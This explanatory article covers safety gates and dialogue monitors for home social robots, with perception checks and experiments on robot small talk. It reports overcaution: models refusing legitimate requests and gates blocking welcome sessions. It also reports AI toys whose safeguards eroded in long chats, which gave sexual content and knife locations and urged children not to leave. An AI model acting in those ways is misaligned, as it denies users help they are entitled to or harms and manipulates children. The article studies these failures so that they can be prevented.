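# Layered safety checks in home social robots: balancing caution and usefulness

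## What a home robot must decide before it speaks or moves

A social robot works mainly by interacting with people, whether it talks, reminds, coaches or keeps them company. Newer ones talk using a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and some can also turn, gesture or roll across a room. A robot like this can do harm at home by what it says, how it moves or when it starts to do either. Designers therefore add checks that run before the robot speaks or moves. Every check prevents some harm but also stops the robot from doing some things people would have liked it to do.

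A coaching robot might sit on the living-room shelf of someone who finds casual conversation hard and has set aside six to seven each evening to practise with it. At ten past six, the robot is due to start, and a talk show is on television. The robot's camera has a clear view of its owner on the sofa. A sleeve is also visible at the edge of the picture, behind a half-open kitchen door. It might belong to a sister who has dropped in, or to a coat on a hook.

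Real robots already approach people this way. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one in Durham, New Hampshire, that rolls into a couple's living room several times a day and offers them exercise. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) discusses an even closer match to the scene, a robot that coached adults with autism in small talk in their own homes.

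A home robot must decide separately whether to start an interaction, what to say, and how to move. Whether it should start depends on who is in the room and what they are doing. A remark such as "Yesterday you talked over me twice" is fair coaching in private but humiliating in front of a visitor. Movement needs its own check because a robot can give a kind, well-timed greeting while its wheels are about to roll over the cat's tail. The decision to start is easy to neglect because most work on safe language models concerns the words. Ramnauth and colleagues found that a large part of the risk in homes came from when the robot engaged, and that the most important safety behaviour was often to do nothing.

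### From sensor data to action

The base model is the language model that proposes what the robot says. Because its proposals may not be fit to speak aloud, a cautious design adds a dialogue monitor, a separate process that judges each proposed utterance and can release it, send it back or replace it. Ramnauth and colleagues call their monitor an observer and the whole arrangement the Grounded Observer.

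Perception checks use camera, microphone or other sensor data to assess the room rather than the words, and they can restrict what the robot may do. Person detection finds and counts people in the camera image. A social-presence classifier uses sound to distinguish conversation involving someone in the home from speech that comes only from a television, radio or other device. (Psychologists use "social presence" differently, to mean the feeling that another being is there.) The gate is the rule that turns the results of the checks into permission to act, an instruction to wait, or a refusal. The fallback is a simple behaviour, such as silence or stopping, that the designer chose in advance for when no proposed action passes.

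At ten past six, the scheduler requests a session. The person detector identifies the owner in the camera image with near certainty, and the sleeve as a possible second person with a confidence of perhaps 0.4. If the designer set the cut-off at 0.5, the program counts one person in the room, but at 0.3 it counts two. Meanwhile, the social-presence classifier processes a few seconds of sound, which is difficult because a talk show consists of people talking and laughing.

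The gate, which decides whether to start a session, receives the results from both the camera and the microphone. The system that Ramnauth and colleagues describe skipped a session when the camera found several people and the sound also suggested a conversation. Under that rule, the outcome in our example depends on whether the camera counts the sleeve as a second person. If it counts only one person, the session goes ahead whatever the microphone picked up. A more cautious gate might wait ten minutes and run the checks again.

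If the gate permits the robot to speak, the base model might propose a remark about how tired the owner looks. The dialogue monitor rejects this as too personal, so the base model proposes a question about the weekend, which passes. If every attempt failed, the robot would use a stock greeting or none at all. Any movement needs separate permission. A robot that can roll must have evidence that the path to the sofa is clear before it moves. Without that evidence, it can speak from where it stands.

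The gate's permission can also become outdated. If the sister walks in two minutes later, the facts behind that decision have changed, so the perception checks have to keep running during the session. The monitor needs the history of the conversation as well as the latest sentence, because a reminder to make eye contact is coaching the first time but becomes nagging by the sixth in a row.

### False permission and false block

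The gate can fail in two ways. A false permission lets the robot act when it should not. For example, the robot might announce that it is time for its user's social-skills practice while his sister is in the kitchen telling him some bad news. A false block stops the robot when acting would have been welcome or useful. For example, the robot might mistake the sleeve of a coat for a second person and stay silent when its owner is alone and hoping for company.

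People notice a false permission at once, but a false block is hard to detect because the log shows a skipped session whether or not the skip was right. A design team that counts only complaints will therefore tend to overestimate the share of errors that are false permissions, and will tighten the gate in response.

Why does tightening have a price? Take a simpler gate that relies on sound alone. The classifier gives each recording a score *s* between 0 and 1, higher when the sound looks more like live conversation, and the gate refuses to start when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Assume that the owner welcomes a session whenever only the television is talking. Then:

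- false permission rate = probability that *s* < *t*, given that people are conversing
- false block rate = probability that *s* ≥ *t*, given that only the television is talking

The designer can adjust only the threshold *t*. Lowering it makes the gate less likely to let the robot start during a conversation but more likely to block it when the owner is free, because more recordings of both kinds score above the threshold. In an invented example of forty evenings, ten have a real conversation and thirty have only television. At a threshold of 0.7, the gate wrongly lets the robot start during four of the ten conversations and wrongly blocks it on three of the thirty television evenings. At 0.4, it wrongly lets the robot start during one conversation and wrongly blocks it on twelve television evenings.

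Reducing one type of error usually increases the other, but not always. If no recording ever scored between 0.4 and 0.7, moving the threshold within that range would change nothing. Better information can also reduce both errors together. A signal that the television is on, or a second microphone by the kitchen door, would separate the two groups of scores more clearly. With the same sensors and classifier, though, the designer is mostly choosing which error to have more of.

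Language checks have the same problem. Ramnauth and colleagues cite work in which toxic-text filters that learned from an imperfect classifier also suppressed harmless phrases. They also point to language models that refuse legitimate requests after safety training. Similarly, a home robot's monitor might reject "How was your mother's funeral?" because funerals are on a list of sensitive subjects, when the owner has been waiting all day for someone to ask.

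How much a given error rate matters depends on how often the robot has to decide. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) considers a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes daily, and a household would certainly return it. The coaching robot decides once a day whether to start, so the same 99% would mean a wrong decision about every three months, which a household might forgive.

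### A supervisor from robotics

Roboticists faced this problem long before robots could hold a conversation. A controller that has learned to drive or to move an arm may perform very well on average and still do something dangerous in a situation its training never covered. Engineers responded by keeping the capable controller and adding a separate safety supervisor, which checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the action looks likely to break a limit, the supervisor alters it or hands control to a simpler backup whose behaviour engineers understand well. The system's safety therefore does not depend on how the main controller learned its skill.

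Ramnauth and colleagues carry this idea over to robots and other systems that talk through language models. They write the set of permitted actions roughly as follows:

A(*s*) = { *a* : *f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) ∈ S for every *ξ* }

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is an action, and *f* gives the situation that follows. The symbol *ξ* stands for whatever the robot cannot predict, such as how a person will react, and S is the set of acceptable situations. The robot may take an action only if it leads to an acceptable situation no matter how the unpredictable part turns out.

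The words "for every" make the rule cautious. If they also cover what the robot cannot make out about the present, its opening line must be acceptable whether the sleeve it sees is a coat or a sister. The less the robot can tell from its sensors, the fewer actions the rule allows, until perhaps only waiting is left. Read this way, the rule produces false blocks when the sensors are poor, even if every part is working as designed.

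However, safety methods from robotics transfer only partly to social behavior. An engineer can calculate a robot arm's stopping distance from its mass and speed, and can prove that the arm will stay within bounds if certain assumptions hold. Nobody can calculate whether a reminder will be tactful or embarrassing. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the robot's estimate of the situation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into tests. The fallback is also weaker, because stopping is often safe for an arm, but silence is a poor response to someone who has just said that he fell in the bathroom.

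### Which robots are in homes now

Most home robots in late 2026 are vacuum cleaners, mowers and similar machines. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), counts almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mainly domestic ones. The IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) registered just 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024. Social companions are becoming more common among older people, and some receive public funding. Intuition Robotics (2026), for example, reports statewide reimbursement in Washington State for its tabletop device, ElliQ. Humanoids are only starting to arrive, and 1X's NEO, on sale for $20,000, still works under a human operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

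An operator can usually tell a coat from a sister. A companion that acts on its own has to manage with its checks.

### Why homes are difficult

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares private homes with care homes. The plainest difference is that a care home usually has staff on site who can move the robot or switch it off. A private household has relatives, visiting carers and remote support, often with long gaps between visits, so a faulty safety check may go uncorrected for days.

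Conditions in the home also change. An owner who chose six o'clock in September may be cooking at that hour in November. Furniture moves, visitors come, and the light changes through the day. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, adds that older people, children and pets can enter the robot's working area at any moment. The same article reports that the crowd at a technology fair in Wuzhen, China, disrupted a robot dog's demonstration of finding lost objects. It also cites a test by the company Figure, whose robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes it had not been trained in, and completed the full task about 56% of the time. The test involved chores rather than conversation, but a coaching robot has to make sense of the same kinds of rooms.

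Noise and obstructed views make the perception checks less reliable. Speech from televisions and radios interferes with microphones meant to pick up voices from across a room, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that speech recognition still does worse with older people in noisy homes, especially when they speak hesitantly. So the robot may miss the quiet "not now" that would have corrected a false permission. Walking frames, chairs and doors hide parts of people from the camera. These problems can occur together. When the television is on in the evening, the microphone picks up its voices, and if the owner dims the lights to watch, the camera's picture gets worse too.

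The robot must also account for problems with its equipment. If the base model runs on a distant server, a weak Wi-Fi connection can delay a reply until it is too late to be useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that the core functions keep running locally when the network drops, and that the robot make clear which services are unavailable. Other faults are harder to spot. A dead microphone produces silence, which a poorly designed gate can't distinguish from a room where nobody is talking. The home system that Ramnauth and colleagues describe therefore ran small watchdog programs solely to check that the camera, microphone and data files were still in order.

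## How a dialogue monitor checks what the robot says

Suppose the equipment works and the gate has allowed a coaching session to start. The owner stumbles over the same opening line for the third time and says, "This is pointless." The base model generates the candidate reply "Let's try the greeting again." It isn't rude or dangerous, so a filter for offensive language would let it through. But a good coach wouldn't say it, because it ignores how the owner feels.

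Ramnauth and colleagues designed the Grounded Observer to catch replies like this before the robot speaks them. Because the monitor is separate from the base model, a designer can add or loosen a rule without retraining anything.

### From proposal to verdict

The monitor first uses small programs called feature extractors to turn the proposed reply and the preceding conversation into a few numbers. One extractor might count the words in the reply, while another might estimate how frustrated the user is from the last several turns. Some extractors are keyword searches and others are neural networks.

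Each overlay then applies one rule to those numbers. Ramnauth and colleagues work through an overlay for empathy. Whenever the user's estimated frustration reaches a set threshold, the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy on a scale from 0 to 1. If it scores less, the overlay returns a short description of the problem, such as "frustration high; empathy insufficient", and a deviation score:

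δ = τ − *e*(*a*)

Here τ is the required score of 0.50 and *e*(*a*) is the empathy score of the proposed reply *a*. The deviation δ measures how far the reply is from meeting the requirement, so the monitor can treat a reply that narrowly misses it differently from one that misses it by a lot.

An overlay can forbid a kind of reply, steer the base model from one kind of reply towards another, or encourage a kind of reply under certain conditions. A coaching robot might have one overlay that bars it from diagnosing its owner, another that moves it from giving advice to asking questions, and a third that encourages it to joke once the owner has made a joke.

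If the reply satisfies every overlay, the robot says it. If the reply falls slightly short, the robot still says it, but the monitor sends the base model advice for later replies, such as to acknowledge frustration more clearly. If the reply falls far short, the monitor holds it back, sends the base model an explanation of what was wrong and has it generate a new reply. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the robot uses a fallback.

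### How much deviation to allow

An overlay's rigidity determines what counts as "slightly short". The designer sets a tolerance ε, and a reply passes if δ ≤ ε. A smaller tolerance makes the overlay more rigid.

Take two replies to the frustrated owner. "Let's try the greeting again" might score 0.21 for empathy, and "That sounds annoying. Shall we try again?" might score 0.47. The wording is invented, but the scores and tolerances are the ones that Ramnauth and colleagues use:

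| Empathy score | Deviation from 0.50 | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | passes, perhaps with advice | blocked |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | blocked | blocked |

At either tolerance, the monitor blocks a reply that ignores the owner's feelings. Tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 affects only replies that were nearly good enough, which are now blocked too. The owner then waits while the base model generates another reply, which may be no better.

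A gap of 0.03 is also probably smaller than the error of any program that scores empathy. At the tighter tolerance, the monitor may therefore pass one reply and block another because of noise in the scores, even though the owner would notice no difference between them. High rigidity suits rules that must be followed fully, such as a ban on harmful content, but for matters of style it mostly produces false blocks.

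The tolerance doesn't have to stay fixed. Ramnauth and colleagues propose an extension, which they have not worked out formally, in which the monitor becomes stricter as a conversation approaches a limit. Their example is a tutor that must not become discouraging. The monitor keeps a running negativity score *n*, based on things like how many blunt corrections the tutor has made recently, and calculates the remaining margin:

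*m* = *n*max − *n*

When the margin is large, the tutor may say that a student's answer is wrong and tell the student to try again. Several corrections in a row shrink the margin, and the monitor then accepts only gentler wording. When the margin is almost gone, the tutor must offer encouragement or ask a supportive question.

The simplest way to link the tolerance to the margin would be to make it a fixed fraction of the margin, such as a tenth. With a limit of 0.8 and a negativity score of 0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.05. Once negativity reaches 0.7, the margin falls to 0.1 and the tolerance to 0.01. If the empathy rule used this tolerance, the coaching robot could give the 0.47 reply early in a pleasant session but not after repeated criticism. That seems closer to how a tactful person behaves than either fixed setting.

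### When no reply passes

Ramnauth and colleagues call the acceptable situations S the safe set, and the actions A(*s*) that lead only to them the admissible action set. No program can work out A(*s*) exactly for a conversation, so the monitor uses an approximation, Aᴼ(*s*), which contains the replies that its overlays accept in situation *s*. It changes the base model's behaviour as follows:

πᴼ(*a* | *s*) ∝ π(*a* | *s*) · 1{*a* ∈ Aᴼ(*s*)}

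The term π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the base model proposes reply *a*. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the monitor accepts the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

A base model might have only three possible replies, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the monitor rejects the most likely one, the other two keep their proportions and rise to 0.75 and 0.25. If it rejects all three, every probability becomes zero, and zeros cannot be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula then produces no reply, so the designer has to supply a fallback separately.

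A real base model could produce practically endless sentences, so the monitor can't check them all in advance. It checks one, and if that fails it asks for another. A strict monitor can quickly use up its attempts. If it allows three retries and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing, all four attempts fail about 6% of the time. If a tighter tolerance cuts that chance to 10%, all four fail about 66% of the time, and the owner mostly hears fallbacks. These figures are pessimistic, because the monitor's advice should improve later attempts.

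The fallback has to suit the situation. TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears* describes a toy that told children, "I can't help with killing you." This looks like a standard refusal given in the wrong place, and silence would have been better for a child. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest a library of fallbacks, each with conditions for its use. For the frustrated owner, the robot might offer a short break.

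A monitor may also need the fallback when some replies do pass. Its scores may be too uncertain, for example because it's unclear whether the owner was joking. Its overlays may also conflict, for example when one requires very short replies and another requires replies that acknowledge feelings. The designer has to decide which matters more.

### Why the monitor follows the whole conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues imagine a care-home resident who tries to chat with a robot by asking how it would spend a sunny weekend. The robot replies with the expected high and low temperatures. One such answer is harmless, but when every answer is like that, the resident gives up on the conversation, even though no single sentence broke a rule.

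A monitor might detect this kind of drift by counting how often the robot offers information that nobody asked for, or how often the user doesn't respond.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to write the rules into the prompt, the instructions that the base model receives before the conversation starts. This often works well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rules. Small changes in wording can change the results, and nothing checks whether the model is still following the rules after twenty turns. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of a support program instructed to recommend professional help when someone may be at risk of self-harm. It may fail to do so when the signs build up gradually and no single message is alarming.

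Another common approach is a filter that sorts messages into categories such as hate speech, sexual content or self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API are examples. Developers can update these filters easily and add them to almost any product. However, a merely tactless reply fits none of the categories. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers combine several checks, but Ramnauth and colleagues argue that such frameworks still mostly examine individual inputs and outputs.

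The difference is smaller than it sounds. A developer can give a filter the full transcript, or repeat the prompt before every reply. A filter with the transcript, graded scores and a way to send advice back to the base model would essentially be a dialogue monitor. Ramnauth and colleagues mainly add a clear structure for doing these things together.

A monitor that follows the conversation so far still can't see where a reply will lead. Ramnauth and colleagues therefore propose a second extension, in which another model simulates the next few turns. In their example, a user says that nobody would care if he disappeared, and the base model suggests that he get some rest and think again tomorrow. The reply is polite and contains nothing forbidden, but if the simulated conversations often end with the user announcing a decision to harm himself, the monitor should reject it and require a proper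 crisis response. The method depends on the simulated user behaving like a real one, and the extra model calls take time.

### The small-talk experiments

The method began with casual conversation. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) first measured how well ordinary language models make small talk. Three volunteers held 150 typed conversations, of about ten messages each, with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. A prompt instructed each model to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. Two research assistants then rated all 1,547 messages on five-point scales without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

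The models scored much higher than the people on wordiness (4.55 against 1.23) and specificity (4.54 against 1.66), but much lower on coherence (1.88 against 4.56). Tone hardly differed. The volunteers complained that the models asked several questions at once or ended the conversation with an offer of further help. One felt reprimanded by a model for expressing an opinion. Another said a model kept returning to stress at work and made the mood worse.

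These problems grew during the conversations, despite the prompt. With each further message, wordiness and specificity rose by about 0.1 points and coherence fell by about the same amount. Over ten messages, each measure changed by nearly one point on a five-point scale.

The researchers then built a monitor around GPT-3.5 Turbo, using one copy of the model to speak and another to observe. The observer didn't receive the full text of each reply. It worked from measurements of length, tone, specificity and coherence, and from a check for the language of assistance, such as "help" or "information". For tone, a standard program called VADER scored both the whole reply and its individual sentences, and the researchers combined the scores:

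*C* = *H* · *w*H + (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ *w*ᵢ

*H* is the score for the whole reply, *s*ᵢ is the score for sentence *i*, *n* is the number of sentences, and the *w* terms are weights. The result ranges from −1 to +1, and the observer treated anything at or below −0.75 as too negative. Including individual sentences helps because one harsh remark can have little effect on the average of a friendly paragraph.

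The same volunteers had 50 conversations with the new system. Of its 250 replies, the monitor allowed 106 (42.4%) while giving the system advice for later replies, and 14 (5.6%) had to be regenerated, which took 23 attempts in all. Compared with the earlier ChatGPT-3.5 conversations, the replies were shorter, less specific, more coherent and slightly more positive. They also varied less in how closely they resembled the volunteers' own messages.

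This result is weaker than it looks because it comes from three people, and the two sets of conversations took place at different times. The raters also scored the same four qualities that the monitor was correcting, and the researchers had used the earlier conversations to set some of its limits. The experiment shows that the monitor could change the scores it targeted, but this may not mean that it made the conversations better.

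An experiment with a robot gives better evidence, because participants could react to whatever they noticed. Twenty-five volunteers aged 19 to 45 talked with Jibo, a tabletop robot, three times with the monitor and three times without it, in random order. Twenty-one said they were dissatisfied with the unmonitored replies, which some called "rambling" or "dry". Twenty-three described the monitored replies with words like "natural" and "relevant".

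The researchers also showed videos to 100 people online, who rated the robot on ten-point scales. The monitored version scored higher by 1.53 points for human-likeness, 1.50 for naturalness, 1.01 for responsiveness and 1.84 for casualness. However, the videos came from only five of the 25 volunteers, so all 100 raters judged the same few conversations. At least one rater usually preferred the unmonitored robot because it behaved more like a machine.

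The team later gave the home coaching robot the same kind of monitor (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, 2025). The 2026 account of the Grounded Observer generalises from these earlier systems.

### The pause before the robot answers

Each regeneration requires another call to the language model, and the robot is silent until it finishes. People hardly notice a short wait on a screen, but it is harder to ignore when a robot is looking at them.

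In the Jibo experiment, ten volunteers mentioned a delay. All five who commented on it in the unmonitored version disliked it, using words such as "awkward" and "slow", while all six who commented on it in the monitored version liked it and found it "human-like" or "thoughtful". Several of the online raters also thought that an irregular pause improved the conversation, although the researchers had edited the videos to even out most of the delays.

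Most of the delay came from converting speech to text and back, and some may have come from Wi-Fi. Both versions had this delay. If the spoken conversations needed regeneration about as rarely as the typed ones did, the monitor caused few of the pauses, so they don't show that regeneration makes a robot seem thoughtful. It is more likely that people who were enjoying the conversation judged the wait more generously.

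That generosity depends on the situation. Drawing on their work with upset schoolchildren, Ramnauth and colleagues warn that even a suitable reply can seem dismissive and make matters worse if it comes late. They argue that a monitor should consider timing when judging whether a reply is acceptable. If the owner has just dropped a pan of hot water, an immediate "Are you all right?" is better than a more sympathetic sentence four seconds later. A monitor with a time limit would use a simple fallback reply when time ran out, even if it had attempts left.

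### Long conversations with AI toys

The best public tests of long conversations with talking machines at home were done on toys, which are similar to social robots and in some cases sold as robots. Toys have a harder task than the coaching robot because a child may ask about anything and won't recognise a bad answer.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The toys' safeguards varied in quality and sometimes broke down entirely. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Two toys sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving, which a filter for explicit content would not catch.

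The safeguards of three AI toys slowly broke down in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, according to a PIRG finding quoted in Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. The toys were Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o; a talking rocket from the company Curio; and the robot Miko 3. A tester who asked each toy only a few questions would have formed a better opinion of them.

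PIRG tested seven toys the following year, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters again became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo had promised a thorough review after tests in 2025, but PIRG judged that any changes the company made were not enough.

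FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma bear after the 2025 tests. In 2026 the bear did better, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. This suggests that safeguards don't have to weaken as a conversation goes on. But PIRG tested finished products from the outside, so the improvement could have come from a new filter, a new prompt or a different base model.

Some toys perform badly even without a long conversation first. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) covers tests of the toys Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rates the overall risk "Unacceptable". Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), which covers the same work, reports that 27% of responses were inappropriate for children.

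Adult researchers held the PIRG conversations, so the results don't measure how often a child at play would hear the same things. But they do show that the safeguards could fail, which led Amazon, Walmart and Macy's to withdraw the toys that the 2026 report had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). In December, Amazon began removing many more AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). If those checks consist of short conversations, they will miss the kind of failure that PIRG found.

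Language models tested outside a toy show a similar pattern. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests where one model played a child and asked another model five questions in a row. Some models that had done well on single questions got worse over the follow-up questions. The weaker models had large drops in their worst conversations, while the stronger ones had smaller drops. Telling the model the child's age did not significantly change the size of the largest drop, which is further evidence that a line in the prompt doesn't prevent drift. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that safe behaviour on the first turn is also a poor guide to later turns when a user is trying to break the rules.

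### How enforceable the limits are

Ramnauth and colleagues describe their framework as a move towards "enforceable behavioral bounds". A monitor can enforce its limits completely in a narrow sense, because a programmer can make sure the robot never says a sentence unless its scores are within tolerance. But acceptable scores don't guarantee a good conversation, which is what the owner cares about.

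Suppose the robot tells its owner, "You sound just like your father." The sentence is short, simple and on topic, and it contains no negative words, so it would probably pass every check in the small-talk system. In some families, though, it would upset the owner. Ramnauth and colleagues offer no absolute guarantee. They accept that the monitor may fail silently when it can't detect a person's mood or the social context, and that the overlays may be incomplete or wrong.

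The small-talk system didn't enforce its limits even in the narrow sense. It released the 106 replies that received advice. To keep conversations moving, it also used a random factor to decide when to force a regeneration and allowed at most three attempts. These were sensible choices for small talk, where a wordy answer does little harm. A ban on medical advice would need a monitor that never lets a violation through because of chance or lack of time.

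It is also unclear whether this design works better than the alternatives. Ramnauth and colleagues present their case studies as proof that such a system can be built and used, and agree that the studies don't show it outperforming other methods in controlled tests. The small-talk experiments compared the monitor with a single prompt given at the start, but not with a prompt repeated before every reply or a filter that could read the whole transcript. Either might have achieved much of the same improvement with less effort.

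Ramnauth and colleagues tested systems built on models older than GPT-4o, which are far behind those available in late 2026. They argue that more capable models need monitoring even more, because a model that can do more can go wrong in more ways. But the stronger models deteriorated less in the tests with simulated children, which is partial evidence against this, although those conversations were only five questions long. A robot with a current model might need its monitor to step in less often. That would mean fewer pauses and false blocks, but also fewer chances for the designer to notice that an overlay was wrong.

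## How the robot detects people and tells live talk from television

The dialogue monitor helps only after a conversation has begun. At ten past six, the coaching robot still has to work out whether its owner is free to talk. It has a camera image with a sleeve at the edge and a few seconds of audio of several people laughing.

### From an image to a head count

Ramnauth and colleagues estimated the number of people in the room with a model from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. YOLO models find and classify objects in one pass, while many earlier detectors worked in two stages, first picking out regions that might contain an object and then classifying each region. *Reacting like Humans* (2023), which describes a robot that responds to frightening sounds, notes that two-stage detectors were usually more precise but became less widely used because YOLO was more efficient. Efficiency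 matters in a home robot, which may have a small computer and has to keep counting people during the session.

The 2018 version that Ramnauth and colleagues cite divides the image into grids of three sizes. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids have 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, and the model predicts three boxes for each cell, or 10,647 in total. For each box, the model estimates the position and size, how likely the box is to contain any object, and how likely that object is to be a person, a chair, a dog and so on. Multiplying the object score by the person score gives the confidence that the box contains a person.

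Almost all of these boxes contain only wall or furniture, so the program first discards every box whose confidence is below a cut-off. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same person. To remove duplicates, the program measures how much each pair overlaps:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

If the overlap exceeds a limit, such as 0.5, the program keeps only the box with the higher confidence. The head count is the number of person boxes left at the end. This count can be too low, for example when two people hug, because their boxes cover nearly the same area and the program may delete one as a duplicate.

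With a lower cut-off, the robot detects more people who are half hidden but also mistakes more coats for people. The cut-off is hard to choose because the confidence score is not a true probability. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that four in ten detections with that score are people, and a designer can only learn the real proportion by checking images from homes. Cut-offs also aren't comparable between models. *AegisBench* (2026) tests person detectors on aerial images for search and rescue. The detector with the strictest cut-off, 0.99 on one set of images, also handled poor light best.

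### Why the count goes wrong at home

Researchers have published few measurements of these errors in living rooms, so most of the evidence comes from other settings. The worst results are from low light, where a detector in one *AegisBench* test found only 2 of 759 people. Detectors did better after further training on artificially darkened images, but they still found only between one in seventeen and one in five people. A home robot should do much better, because a person on a sofa fills far more of the image than the hikers seen from the air in these tests, but it may still miss people when the lights are low.

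Furniture can make a robot miss people or detect people who aren't there. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for finding the kinds of image that a vision model handles badly, gives obstructed views as the main reason for both errors, with examples including pillows, couches, desks and plants. A cushion can hide most of a person, and the visible part of an object can look like part of a body. These explanations fit the sleeve behind the kitchen door, but they don't show how often such errors happen.

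Detectors can also miss people who are lying down if most of the people in the training images were standing or sitting. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a detector that looks for the way clothing reflects light at different wavelengths instead of relying on body shape. It depends on ambient light such as sunlight, and its developers have not verified that it works indoors or at night. It would also be a poor choice for this living room because it could mistake a coat on a hook for a person.

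Small children are easy to miss because they take up fewer pixels than adults and fit behind an armchair. Televisions can cause the opposite error. A YOLO model learns to find people in pictures, so it may count a newsreader on the screen as a person in the room. The designer can make the program ignore the television's part of the image, but then it will also ignore anyone standing in front of the screen. A depth sensor is a better solution because it can tell a flat screen from a person.

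*An Event-triggered System for Social Persuasion and Danger Alert* (2025) gives some idea of how much homes differ. It reports a trial of a camera system in five households for four or five days each. The cameras looked for particular events rather than counting people, but similar problems arose. Detection was worse in poor light, and in two households one type of event registered unusually often because the camera's view included a rectangular television or wall tiles. The system calculated its threshold separately for each household, which would be sensible for a head count too.

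A robot can also take ten images and use the most common count of people. This corrects brief errors, such as missing somebody who turns away for a moment. The robot will still miscount if it mistakes a coat for a person, because the coat looks the same in all ten images.

### Learning to recognise live talk

The coaching robot's social-presence classifier comes from *Is Someone There Or Is That The TV?* (Georgiou, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2023) and labels speech as live talk or media.

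No single cue separates live talk from television and other audio. Podcast interviews sound unscripted, unlike much television dialogue, and football broadcasts are full of crowd noise that studio recordings usually lack. Even a perfect loudspeaker detector wouldn't be enough, because during a video call some voices come from a loudspeaker while somebody in the room is talking back.

Georgiou and colleagues therefore trained a program on examples to tell the difference. They gathered about 30 hours of audio and cut it into five-second samples. For the media half, they played dramas, comedies, reality shows, news, sport and radio through five devices, from a phone to a television set. They recorded these in a bedroom, a playroom and a kitchen, with the microphone between one and ten feet away. They used these recordings instead of the original sound files because television sound reaches a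 robot only after it has crossed a room and picked up echoes.

The live half of the training data came from CHiME-5, a public collection of recordings from dinner parties where four people talked for at least two hours. Both halves used the same model of microphone, because otherwise the program might have learned to tell two microphones apart instead of telling live talk from television.

It could still have learned some other peculiarity of the dinner parties. To check, the researchers tested it on live talk they had recorded themselves. They used family conversations from three homes, some with a tap running or plates clattering, and video calls with one person in the room and the others speaking through a laptop or phone.

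The program first reduces each five-second sound sample to 83 numbers, then analyzes those instead of the sound itself. The largest group, 26 of them, describes the overall shape of the frequency spectrum, which helps make one voice sound different from another. Another 24 describe how the energy is spread over the twelve notes of the musical scale. Most of the rest measure variation in loudness, how noisy the sound is, and the contrast between strong and weak frequencies. One estimates the tempo, because commercials often have music with a beat. None of the numbers represents a word, so the program can't tell what people are discussing.

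Georgiou and colleagues compared six standard learning algorithms. *K*-nearest neighbours labels a new sample according to the training samples most similar to it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary between the two classes, and a support vector classifier can draw a curved one that leaves as wide a margin as possible on each side. Quadratic discriminant analysis and Gaussian naive Bayes assume that the data in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers preferred these methods to deep neural networks because their dataset was modest and many social robots have little computing power.

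### Tests in unfamiliar rooms

Georgiou and colleagues tested the classifier on whole recordings held back from training. The common method of shuffling all the samples and holding some back would have made the classifier look better than it was. Neighbouring samples from the same soap opera sound much alike, so if one were in the training data, the classifier could label the other correctly by recognising the programme. In harder tests, they also held back all the media from one room, one loudspeaker or one microphone distance. In the hardest, the room, loudspeaker and microphone distance were all new to the classifier.

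They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of samples in a class that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for live talk and media. These are the results on the combined test of family conversations, video calls and media:

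| Algorithm | New recordings | New room, loudspeaker and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector classifier | 93.7 | 85.3 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8 | 85.0 |
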